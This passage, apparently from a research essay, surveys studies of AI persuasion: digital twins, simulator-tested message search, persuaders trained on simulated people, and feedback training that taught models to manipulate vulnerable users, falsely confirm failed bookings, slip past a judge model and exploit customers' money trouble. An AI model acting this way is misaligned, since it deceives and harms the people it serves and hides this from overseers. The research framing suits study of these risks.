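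*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) measured this correlation for 164 outcomes in 19 studies, using twins built from people's answers to more than 500 questions. The correlation averaged about 0.2, which means the predictions could account for about 4 per cent (0.2 squared) of the variation between people. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same language model with no personal data.

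They also found five distortions in the twins' answers. The answers relied too heavily on group stereotypes, varied less from twin to twin than real people's answers do, represented some kinds of people better than others, showed ideological biases, and were too rational. The excess rationality would be a particular problem for a manipulator, because the borrower is tired and frightened and may skip the terms of the loan, while her twin will tend to answer as if it had read them.

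Twins do better at recognising how someone writes. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gave models samples of a person's microblog posts or Telegram messages, or material on a character from a novel, and asked them to pick the real reply from four, where a random guess would be right 25 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 76.2 per cent of the time and GPT-5 71.2 per cent, with only 15 to 30 past items per person on average. On a subset that people also attempted, a majority vote of humans got 66 per cent and GPT-5 got 60, though models newer than these 2025 ones may well have overtaken the human vote. However, vocabulary alone can give away who wrote a reply, and recognising how a woman phrases things is far from enough to predict which phrasing would get her to borrow.

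Deng and colleagues suspected that 500 answers helped so little in Peng and colleagues' studies because the models used them poorly, not because they needed more. They worked with a part of Twin-2K-500 that asks people whether they would buy a product at a given price. With a person's whole survey history in the prompt, a small model (GPT-5.4 nano) correctly predicted 57 per cent of these yes-or-no decisions in one wave of the survey and 56 per cent when people answered again later.

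Deng and colleagues then had a language model propose which traits might matter, look for evidence of them in the earlier answers, and keep those that improved its predictions. This left seven survey questions, four about restraint in spending and three about a taste for uncommon brands, along with a rule for when each trait applies. With only these in the prompt, the small model got 62 and 63 per cent right on people and products that had played no part in the search. Larger models with the full history did not reliably beat that. The test involved just 30 people and one kind of decision. Even the improved twins fell far short of the 85 per cent rate at which people repeated their own answers on a retest (this time the twins' scores are not divided by that rate). Still, the result illustrates how little an operator needs to know about one person once it has learned from others what to look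 for.

Fan and colleagues take the twins' mistakes for granted and correct for them afterwards. Their method predicts how people will answer a question that nobody has answered yet, which for the loan company would be a phrasing that no user has seen. It works in two steps:

1. Ask the twins both the old questions and the new one, and learn how their answers to the old questions predict their answers to the new one.
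2. Apply the same rule to the real people's answers to the old questions.

The twins only have to capture how answers to different questions are related. Their ratings for science-fiction films may all be too high, for example, and still show that people who like one tend to like another. Fan and colleagues tested this on 500 users of the film-rating site MovieLens by hiding one film at a time and predicting its ratings. The method raised the correlation between predicted and real ratings from 0.349 for the plain twins to 0.516, a gain of 48 per cent. Putting the same human ratings into the prompt raised it only to 0.406.

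Across all of Fan and colleagues' tests, the best version of the method raised the correlation by between 11 and 417 per cent. The upper figure partly reflects a low starting point. A gain of 417 per cent multiplies a correlation by 5.17, and since no correlation can exceed 1, those twins must have started below 0.2. Fan and colleagues add that the method can also predict a new user's answers from those of earlier users if people and questions are swapped.

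### How good the guess has to be

Twins don't have to be very accurate to be worth using, but they do have to beat the best untailored message. In the three-message example, the operator sends B (+6 for group 1, +1 for group 2) to the people it places in group 1, and C (+1 and +5) to the rest. A correct guess yields 5.5 points on average. A wrong guess yields 1 point in either group. If the operator guesses correctly with probability p, whichever group the person is in, the average effect is

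5.5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4.5p

Sending A to everyone yields 4, so tailoring does better only if 1 + 4.5p is greater than 4, which requires p to be greater than two thirds.

| Share of people placed in the right group | Average effect of tailoring | Compared with sending everyone A |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (coin toss) | 3.25 | −0.75 |
| 53% | 3.39 | −0.61 |
| 57% | 3.57 | −0.43 |
| 67% | 4.00 | 0 |
| 74% | 4.33 | +0.33 |
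| 100% | 5.50 | +1.50 |

The 53, 57 and 74 per cent figures are the accuracies of people, the best frontier models and the fine-tuned models, respectively, in the AISI game. The comparison is only illustrative, because the effects are invented and the detail a player conceals isn't necessarily easier or harder to infer than the trait that decides which message works on her. Still, it gives an idea of how a system can read someone better than people can and still do worse by using that knowledge than by ignoring it.

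The correlations for digital twins can go on the same scale, at least roughly. Suppose the predictions and the real reactions both follow bell curves, and the two groups are the people above and below the median. Then a correlation of r puts someone in the right group with probability

p = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A correlation of 0.2, the average that Peng and colleagues found, gives 56 per cent. On MovieLens, the plain twins would reach 61 per cent and the corrected twins 67 per cent, which is just above the break-even point. That point corresponds to a correlation of exactly 0.5. Tastes in films are probably easier to predict than reactions to an argument, so this comparison is generous.

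The analysis so far assumes that the operator tailors to everybody, but a sensible operator would tailor only when it is fairly sure of someone's group and send A otherwise. In the example, B is the best choice for anyone with more than a 60 per cent chance of being in group 1, C is best for anyone with more than a 75 per cent chance of being in group 2, and A is best for everyone in between. Suppose a system is right about 81 per cent of the fifth of people who are easiest to read and slightly more than half of the rest, which makes it right about 57 per cent of people overall. Tailoring to everyone would yield 3.57 points. Tailoring only to the easily read fifth would yield 4.13, more than sending everyone A. A low average accuracy is therefore weak reassurance for people in general and no reassurance for those who are easy to read.

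This works only if the system's confidence matches how often it is right. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026), a small pilot study of what chatbots infer about their users, found that confidence did not always match accuracy, particularly for inferences that were neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. An overconfident system would send B to people who are really in group 2, whom A would have moved four times as far.

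## Testing messages on a model before the person sees them

An operator with a model of one person can test messages on it to look for the best one, as the loan assistant did with its two hundred phrasings. The operator can also train a language model in advance by having it talk to thousands of simulated people and rewarding it whenever they give in. The language model then learns to write effective messages on the first attempt.

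With both methods, the system can reset the twin after every attempt, so it can test each of the two hundred phrasings on a twin that has not been given any of the others. This is impossible with a real borrower, because reading the first phrasing changes how she receives the second. The experiment is very clean, but it measures the twin's responses, and the borrower may respond differently.

### How much a search can gain

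Suppose the true effects of the candidates on the borrower follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of s points. The system can't see these effects. It sees only the simulator's scores, which also follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r with the true effects. A candidate that scores z standard deviations above average then has a true effect that is, on average, r × s × z points above average. If the system generates n independent candidates, the top score will on average be m(n) standard deviations above the mean, where m(n) is a number that statisticians have tabulated. Compared with sending a candidate at random,

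expected gain = r × s × m(n)

With s = 2 points, this gives:

| Candidates | m(n) | Gain if r = 0.3 | Gain if r = 0.6 | Gain the simulator predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 6.5 |

The simulator's accuracy (r) matters much more than the number of candidates tested. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 roughly doubles the gain, and so does doubling r. Beyond 1,000, extra candidates add even less. A simulator with r = 0.3 would need about two million candidates to match what one with r = 0.6 gets from a hundred.

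The last column assumes that the simulator's scores vary as much as the true effects do. The best of a hundred candidates then scores 5.0 points above average, but its true effect is only 1.5 points above average, because it ranked first partly for being a good message and partly because the simulator overrated it. The prediction is too high by a factor of 1/r, whatever the number of candidates. An operator who knows r can correct the prediction by multiplying it by r, but measuring r requires trying messages on real people.

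This r compares different messages for the same person, whereas the correlation of about 0.2 found for digital twins in general compares different people on the same question. A simulator that has no information about the borrower could still have a fairly high r if it predicts which arguments usually work.

For that reason, much of the gain from a search may not come from tailoring. Suppose the individual effects vary half as much from message to message as the general effects do, and independently of them. Their variances add, so the standard deviation of the total effect is √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12 times that of the general effects. Searching with a perfect model of the borrower would then gain only 12 per cent more than searching with a perfect model of the average person.

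*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* includes a test of this kind of search on real people. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn of a new conversation, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. With open-source models, this increased opinion change by 2.32 points. Conversations in the experiments averaged seven turns, so each choice contributed perhaps a third of a point.

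The search added only 0.63 points on average with the leading commercial models of the time, such as GPT-4.5, and it added nothing in one of the two studies. The researchers suggest that these models give more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. This corresponds to a small s in the formula. Giving the reward model personal data about the participant added no more than one point.

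### Do simulated people react like real ones?

The reward model in that experiment was trained on real conversations about the same kind of topic. An operator without such records would have to rely on a language model's general predictions of how people react.

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes their mind. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) took 3,016 pairs of replies to the same post, where one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other had not. They asked eight language models to play the poster and judge each reply. The models were wrong 41 to 46 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. This corresponds to an r of roughly 0.1 to 0.3, by the formula used earlier to convert the twins' correlations into accuracy. The 0.3 in the table is therefore about the best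 to expect from a simulator given one post by the person and no other information about her.

The models' mistakes were also similar to one another. Replies that introduced new material were more likely to persuade people, but the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. The models gave less weight than people did to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility. Chen and colleagues found that the models agreed with one another considerably more than with humans, so averaging several models' predictions would probably leave most of the error.

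Personal data should help, and in one study of health messages it did. Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, used data from 301 American smokers aged 18 to 30, who had each rated ten messages about giving up. Each twin received a participant's profile and seven of her ratings, and predicted the other three on a five-point scale. The table gives the share of predictions that were exactly right:

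| Question | Best digital twin | Best language model without past ratings |
|---|---|---|
| How good is the content? | 49% | 39% |
| Would it help you cope with a craving? | 45% | 34% |
| Would it help you quit or cut down? | 49% | 33% |

Conventional statistical models predicted at most 38 per cent of the ratings correctly. They were a weak baseline because they used only facts about the participant, and so had to predict the same rating for every message she read. When Han and colleagues grouped the ratings into positive, neutral and negative, the best twins were right 66 to 75 per cent of the time.

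These figures probably overstate how well the twins could choose a message. Someone who has given seven high ratings will probably give an eighth, so a twin can become more accurate by learning this habit, without learning which messages suit her. Han and colleagues also had the models pick the most promising messages. People rated these picks higher than random ones and less than half a point below the messages they had rated highest. But random choice is an easy baseline to beat, as in the three-message example. The smokers also rated only how helpful a message seemed, and nobody measured whether they smoked less.

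A simulator that looks accurate can still be easy to fool. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue with people about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid", and asked them after every message how much they agreed with the claim. About half the people barely changed their answers, while the rest changed theirs a lot early on and then drifted partway back.

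Moore and colleagues then replaced the people with three kinds of simulated target. One was an ordinary language model told to play a person. Another was also given a description of how beliefs about the topic depend on one another. The third was a Bayesian network, which stores a probability for each of several related beliefs. A language model broke each message into separate claims, the network adjusted its probabilities, and the language model turned the result into a reply. Another language model scored 50 conversations of each kind on how human the target seemed, from 0 to 100. Real people scored 80, the Bayesian target 81, and the other two 65 and 64.

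The Bayesian target seemed more human to a language model, but it was hardly better than the other two at predicting what particular people would do. In a small test on a single topic, its average error was 0.143 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.145 for each of the others.

A cruder test distinguished between the simulators much better. Moore and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with a persuader that only repeated that the claim was true, or that it was false. The ordinary simulated target moved 7.6 points further on a 100-point scale than it had with GPT-5, while the Bayesian target moved 6.9 points less. In one case, the ordinary target's belief that governments should have the right to censor the internet started at 3 per cent. It stayed there after GPT-5's arguments but rose to 92 per cent after simple repetition. Among six persuaders, repetition ranked second with the ordinary target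 and last with the Bayesian one.

Flaws like this are worse for a search than ordinary noise. Suppose one candidate in a hundred is a dud that the simulator always scores highest but that has only an average effect on the real person. A search over ten candidates includes at least one dud about 10 per cent of the time, a search over a hundred 63 per cent of the time, and a search over a thousand almost always. With r = 0.3 and s = 2 points, the expected gain falls from about 0.8 points with ten candidates to 0.5 with a hundred and almost zero with a thousand. The bell-curve formula leaves out such duds, so the gain it predicts always rises with more trials. Moore and colleagues call the changes in ranking a warning sign for anyone using a simulator as an optimisation objective.

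Giving simulated people richer backgrounds also makes them harder to fool. In *A Thousand Faces*, Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou (2026) give the example of two people who both find camping exhausting and want a restful weekend. One remembers a leaking tent, and the other remembers doing all the shopping, driving and cooking. An offer of a better tent addresses only the first person's reason. A twin that included their opinions but not their memories would not distinguish between them.

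Zhuang and colleagues created 1,000 simulated people with histories of this kind. Their best persuasion method succeeded with 37 per cent of them, compared with 89 to 100 per cent on three older sets of simulated people. Part of the gap arose because they used a stricter rule, counting only acceptance with no conditions left open. The success rate also depended heavily on which language model played the people and judged the outcome. It was 49 per cent with GPT-5 nano and 10 per cent with a Qwen model. They didn't measure how often real people with these histories would have agreed, so the lower figures aren't necessarily more realistic. A success rate on simulated people means little until someone has checked it against real people.

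### Training a persuader on simulated people

Training uses the simulator far more than a single search does, because the persuader gets thousands of conversations to learn what earns a reward. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model this way in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, using conversations about health care, money, work, education and relationships. The persuader had to infer from each conversation the simulated person's hidden reason for resisting, such as a firm belief, a threat to their identity or a dislike of being pushed.

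A reward that arrives only at the end of a conversation gives little information about which remark made the difference. Liu and colleagues therefore asked the simulated person yes-or-no questions after every reply, such as whether it was now more open to the proposal, and rewarded the persuader when the answers improved. Unlike a real person, the simulated one could be copied, so they put the questions to a temporary copy and the conversation continued unaffected.

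The trained persuader won full acceptance in 52.5 per cent of 120 new scenarios, compared with 35.8 per cent for a version trained with rewards only at the end and 25.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best untrained model. The trained persuader usually opened with questions about the person's concerns, then moved on to concrete plans and requests for a commitment. Competent human salesmen work in roughly the same way, which is some reason to think it learned more than the quirks of one simulator.

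The persuader could also learn to get better answers to the questions without winning agreement. When Liu and colleagues doubled the weight on the intermediate answers, the persuader improved those answers just as much. The simulated people reported being more receptive, but the persuader won their full acceptance only 30 per cent of the time.

Without further training, the persuader did well against people simulated by other language models, with 75 per cent acceptance from GPT-5.6 Luna and 45 per cent from Claude Haiku 4.5. Liu and colleagues did not test it on humans and describe how well it would work on them as an open question.

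Other work on training against simulated audiences has the same gap:

- In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a small persuader trained against one Llama model also improved against Mistral and Qwen models, though it remained weaker than the leading models of the time.
- Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, trained simulated prosecutors on cases from London's Old Bailey court. Some faced only courts that weighed evidence by the rules of probability, while others also faced courts with human biases, such as clinging to a first impression. The varied training produced 2.5 to 12 per cent more belief change, even against GPT-5-mini.

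Because the models agreed so much with one another on ChangeMyView, a persuader's success against several of them is weaker evidence than it seems that it will persuade a person. If all the models are too easily persuaded by replies that stay close to the original post, a persuader that exploits this flaw will succeed with each model but fail with a person.

Simulators can be tied more closely to people by using records of their real decisions. Cheng and colleagues used verdicts from more than 56,000 Old Bailey cases to estimate how individual judges had weighed evidence. With the stronger language models, simulated judges that followed these estimates matched the real verdicts more often than simulated judges built from written descriptions. But even real records may give a weak signal. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) rewarded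 a persuader using predictors of how people respond to a charity appeal. The predictor for changes of mind explained only about 6 per cent of the variation, equivalent to a correlation of 0.25.

Older work shows that a trained system can persuade real people when it learns from people. In *Refine and Imitate* (2020), a system trained with reinforcement learning and demonstrations by human persuaders asked real people to give to charity. They gave 53 cents on average, compared with 35 cents in earlier conversations where humans did the asking. The two groups of donors were different, so this doesn't show that the system was the better persuader. None of these studies compared a persuader trained on simulated people with its untrained version on real people, so they don't settle whether that training makes a system more persuasive to real people.

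### Persuading without a model of the person

Testing a message on a model of someone is useful only if persuading them depends on knowing what they believe and want. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, using a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by telling them facts about the proposals. The target starts out preferring a second proposal and would prefer the third if they knew all the facts. To win against a perfectly logical target, the persuader must reveal the right facts and leave others out. Revealing facts at random would win at most 7.5 per cent of the time.

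In the "revealed" version of the game, the persuader could see what the target knew and wanted. In the "hidden" version, it had to ask or guess. Moore and colleagues compared human persuaders with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, against three kinds of target. The table gives the share of games each persuader won:

| Target | o3, hidden | o3, revealed | Humans, hidden | Humans, revealed |
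|---|---|---|---|---|
| A logical bot | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| People playing an assigned role | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own preferences | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

The bot answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and only relevant facts could change its choice. o3 did no better than chance when it had to find out the bot's preferences. It asked fewer questions than the human persuaders and revealed about twice as many facts, often including ones it should have withheld. Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 showed no sign of taking another mind into account when planning, but add that limits on its memory or general planning could produce the same result.

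The same scattershot approach worked against people. In the hidden games with role-players, o3 won half the time, even though it asked fewer than one question in every two games. The facts it revealed would have persuaded the logical bot only 2 per cent of the time, so people evidently responded to something else. They volunteered what they cared about, and when two proposals looked equally good to them, they may have gone along with the persuader's favourite, whereas the bot always stuck with its first choice. In some conversations with people who had their own preferences, o3 also seems to have changed what they valued, for instance by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems.

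The role-players almost never chose worse than the bot would have on the same facts, and in 19 per cent of games they chose better, because some proposals suited both sides. The messages therefore didn't work mainly by tricking people into bad choices.

An operator can therefore persuade people quite well without a digital twin, and a system that does poorly on tests of understanding other minds may still be very persuasive. It is less clear whether a good model of the person would add much. Among people with their own preferences, o3's success rose from 43 to 94 per cent when it could see what they knew and wanted. But those figures come from only 23 and 18 games, after Moore and colleagues excluded more than half of the games in that experiment, mostly because the target's first choice didn't match their stated preferences. With looser exclusions, the difference was no longer statistically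 significant. Among the role-players, the rise from 51 to 66 per cent could easily have been chance. A twin would also be a poorer source of information than people's own survey answers, which o3 saw in the revealed games with real preferences.

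## How training on user feedback can produce targeted manipulation

The loan company could find out what works on the woman with the broken car without a digital twin, by training its assistant directly on what users do. The training would count every accepted loan as a success and make the replies that led to it more likely. If frightened people accept more loans when the assistant mentions their car, the assistant will learn to mention the car to frightened people, even if nobody at the company thought of it.

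A tactic that most people dislike can still pay off, as long as the system can tell who falls for it. Suppose users rate each reply out of ten. Most give honest advice an 8 and flattery a 2, but a few give honest advice a 5 and flattery a 9. Flattering one of these few gains 4 points, and flattering anyone else loses 6. If p is the chance that a user is one of the few, flattery raises the expected rating when

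4p > 6(1 − p), or p > 0.6

Suppose 2 per cent of users rate flattery above honesty and the system can't tell which users they are. The chance p that a given user is one of them is 0.02, so flattery would lower the system's expected rating. But if all of them share some detail that only one in a hundred other users has, p is about 0.67 among people with that detail. The system then gets its best ratings by flattering everyone with that detail and being honest with everyone else.

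### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave the first clear demonstration that training can find this strategy by itself. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training and at first behaved well almost everywhere. The users were also language models. They rated the replies from 1 to 10, in four kinds of conversation:

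| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants approval for a harmful habit, such as gambling, drug use or theft | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error | Claim that the booking worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks |
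| Politics | The user asks a slanted question | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In each round of training, the researchers used the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. They adjusted the model to produce more conversations like the thumbs-up examples and fewer like the thumbs-down ones, then collected new conversations with it. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

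This result is not very surprising, since every simulated user rewarded the bad replies. In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues therefore made most users sensible enough to prefer good advice. The rest had profiles describing them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they still rewarded it for encouraging their harmful habits. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the vulnerable group shrank.

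In one example, a restaurant owner who has been off methamphetamine for three days asks whether he should take a little to get through his shifts. The model, in this case trained on a mix of users of whom 10 per cent were vulnerable, was given two versions of his profile. When the profile described him as too dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the model told him that he needed the drug. When it described him as willing to examine what his addiction had done to his family, the model warned him about relapsing and offered to look for other ways to cope.

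The researchers had also asked this model to write out its reasoning privately before replying. In the first case, the reasoning included a plan to validate the man's beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". More often, the model justified harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence of a plan to manipulate.

Williams and colleagues tested whether the model needed the word "gullible" to identify vulnerable users by making favourite colour the only difference between the two groups' profiles. The vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to target those described as gullible. The researchers suspect that describing someone as gullible makes a safety-trained model more careful at first. Removing such words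 from users' profiles would therefore not be enough to protect them, because the model can use any other detail that correlates with vulnerability.

In another version, the two groups had no profiles and sent identical opening messages, so the model could distinguish them only through conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 per cent of conversations with the others. Half the users in this version were vulnerable, so a wrong guess carried a smaller penalty than it would if only 2 per cent were.

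### How averages hide the harm

Williams and colleagues ran the trained models through standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language. The scores often barely differed from the original model's, even for models trained only on vulnerable users. The model trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users scored the same as the original.

If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, an assistant that harms all of them and nobody else has an overall failure rate of 2 per cent when the test users resemble the real ones. Its failure rate can be zero on a test of quiz questions and unfinished sentences that give no sign of who is asking. In the flattery example, flattering the vulnerable 2 per cent raises the average rating to 8.02, from 7.94 when everyone gets honest advice. A company that looked only at the average would conclude that the new version was slightly better.

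The remedies Williams and colleagues tried were disappointing. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75 per cent of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and veto the harmful ones before the assistant could learn from them. They tried several versions, including one with a written set of principles and one that graded harm on a five-point scale. Vetoes often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, vetoes stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had worked. The assistant learned instead to ask whether the user really wanted to go, which the veto didn't catch and which would be harder to notice.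 GPT-4o-mini could see that the booking had failed, and its instructions mentioned hiding errors as an example of deception.

In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the bad conversations, but the model still learned to behave badly from the borderline ones that remained. Even a judge that catches nearly all bad conversations may therefore not be enough, because training keeps rewarding the ones it misses.

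### What happens with real feedback

The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers decided what the vulnerable users would reward. It shows that a system trained on feedback will learn to target such users if they exist and it can recognise them, but not how many there are. Some of the situations were also artificial, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. The booking tool always failed, for example, and in the advice setting people who did the harmful thing had a good experience.

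Simulated users may also underrate emotional appeals, as the language models did on ChangeMyView. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) used 1.17 million answers from three online platforms. Language models that tried to make an answer more engaging added evidence and explanations, but the answers that actually engaged people were more emotional and expressive. Training on real reactions could therefore teach more emotional tactics than training on simulated ones.

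The best-known case with real users is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, among other changes. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Before the release, OpenAI's own tests generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but a few expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

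This confirms that training on approval can make a deployed model worse in ways that average ratings miss. But it isn't a case of targeting, since nothing that OpenAI reported suggests that the model learned to flatter only those who were susceptible. (It did find that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the flattery worse.)

Meta ran a more controlled test, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It trained its chatbot partly on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users can give its replies. In a live trial, the version trained most heavily on these reactions got 28 per cent more hearts than the ordinary version. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The chatbot became more cheerful, but its helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent. It also learned to say goodbye too early, because people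 often give a heart at the end of a conversation.

Saying goodbye too early is a fairly harmless trick. But hearts are so rare that a 28 per cent rise means only about 28 more per 100,000 replies. An increase that small could come from pleasing everyone slightly more or from pleasing a few people much more. Han and colleagues didn't test whether the chatbot treated susceptible users differently.

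Some developers see training on users' real reactions as a solution to reward hacking. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a video recommendation system, argues that this reduces the risk because a system can exploit errors in a reward model, while real behaviour reflects real preferences. In live tests, training directly on user behaviour raised watch time by 0.61 per cent, slightly more than training with a reward model did. Removing the reward model does prevent the system from exploiting that model's errors, but the system can still influence users. For example, a user who believes a booking was made may sincerely give a thumbs-up even if it never happened.

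Real people may reward replies that are bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, replace her values or lead her to act against them. The flagged conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were also above average where users had visibly adopted a false belief, but well below average where users had acted against their own values. Many users in that last group had already expressed regret.

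This is the best evidence so far that some real users resemble the simulated ones in the therapy setting, though nobody knows how those people would have rated a better reply. Severe cases were rare in a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort beliefs, and about one in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user.

Companies don't usually train on raw approval alone, which limits the worry. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a kind of reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had it choose the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Giving it more replies to choose from didn't much change how often it chose a disempowering one. So the model didn't reproduce users' apparent preference for such replies, but it didn't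 counteract it either. The result is again an average, so it doesn't show whether the model scored such replies higher for some kinds of user and lower for others.

Meta took a similar approach with its chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that users' reactions were too noisy to serve as the main reward, so Meta relied mostly on trained annotators. It also predicted whether a user would keep chatting or give a thumbs-up, but used these predictions only to select training examples. The best new versions still increased the depth of users' engagement by up to 19.4 per cent. Relying on annotators probably also makes targeting less likely because, as Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

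No study has yet shown a deployed model learning from real feedback to target vulnerable people. Models can target them without that training, though, if an operator gives them something to sell. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models scripted customers and a hidden sales goal. In one case, an airline customer short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a goal, the assistant recommended the refund every time. When instructed to get her to take the voucher, it recommended the voucher "considering how tight things are right now".

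Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or money trouble in this way. Across the nine open models, the goal raised the share of such replies by 10.4 percentage points more when customers said money was tight than when they said it was no issue. The instruction used for these figures named only the option to sell and didn't mention weaknesses. Not every model complied, and GPT-6.1 Sol pushed the operator's choice in at most 2.1 per cent of replies. If a model already uses money trouble as a sales argument, training on completed sales can reward that tactic without the model first having to find it by chance.

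### When better data hurts the customer

Economists have studied companies that deliberately exploit what they know about their customers. *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023) starts from the common view that more data helps customers because it lets a platform recommend better products, and examines when this is true.

In their model, every product is either good or bad, and some bad products are "glossy" at first. Gloss is anything that hides the problem for a while, such as an attractive design or a cost that comes later. A loan with low payments for two years and high ones afterwards would count. The model has three main quantities:

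- λ is the share of bad products that start out glossy.
- ρ is the rate at which gloss wears off, so it lasts 1/ρ on average.
- γ is the rate at which a bad product reveals itself once it has no gloss.

The customer knows that glossy products exist, but not which ones they are. Each month without bad news makes her more confident in the product she has bought, and the platform charges her exactly what she expects that product to be worth. But the platform can tell from data on similar customers which products will be glossy for her. Her only mistake is that she doesn't realise this, and so draws no conclusion from the platform's choice to offer her this product rather than another.

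Suppose that a good product is worth $100 a month to her and a bad one nothing, that half of all products are good, and that half the bad ones are glossy (λ = 0.5). She will pay $50 for a product she knows nothing about. Since only bad products are glossy, a glossy one is certainly bad, and a product without gloss is good with probability

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3

At the starting price of $50 a month, a product without gloss therefore gains her $16.67 a month on average, because it gives her $66.67 of value, while a glossy one loses her the whole $50. If the platform knows no more than she does, three quarters of the products it offers have no gloss, and she breaks even on average, but with data the platform can choose which kind she gets.

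Its choice depends on how long the gloss lasts. Suppose a bad product without gloss takes a month on average to reveal itself (γ = 1 per month). The table gives the chance that she has had no bad news after six months and is still buying:

| Product | Gloss lasts a week on average | Gloss lasts two years on average |
|---|---|---|
| Glossy, certainly bad | under 1% | 81% |
| Not glossy, probably good | 67% | 67% |

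If a worthless product looks good for only a week, a platform that wants to keep selling to a customer for the next six months will use its data to steer her away from it, which helps her. If the product looks good for two years, the same platform will offer it to her first. By the sixth month, she will be 71 per cent sure that it is good and will pay $71 a month for it.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, in general, the platform's data makes customers better off on average when gloss wears off fast enough (ρ is above some threshold) and worse off when it wears off slowly enough (ρ is below a lower threshold). The thresholds depend on the other quantities, including how much the platform and the customer care about the future. The platform's profits rise in both cases, so higher profits from personalisation are no evidence that customers have good reasons for liking what they get.

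When gloss lasts, a larger choice of products can harm customers rather than help them as it normally would, because the platform does the choosing. In the example, each product has a 25 per cent chance of being glossy. The chance that a platform has at least one glossy product is 44 per cent with two products and 94 per cent with ten.

The model leaves out competition, which might hurt a platform that sells bad products. Acemoglu and colleagues also don't know whether customers would eventually realize they were being manipulated. If customers did, the manipulation could stop, because the platform couldn't use what it knows about gloss on someone who treated any unexpected recommendation as a warning.

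Acemoglu and colleagues' platform seeks profit and works out how to get it, whereas Williams and colleagues' assistant can manipulate users without a motive or a theory of how they think, because training keeps whatever got good ratings. Both kinds of manipulation work only because the person can't tell why something appeals to her. The platform's customer takes the absence of bad news as a sign of quality, and the traveller using the assistant takes a confirmation message to mean that she has a ticket.

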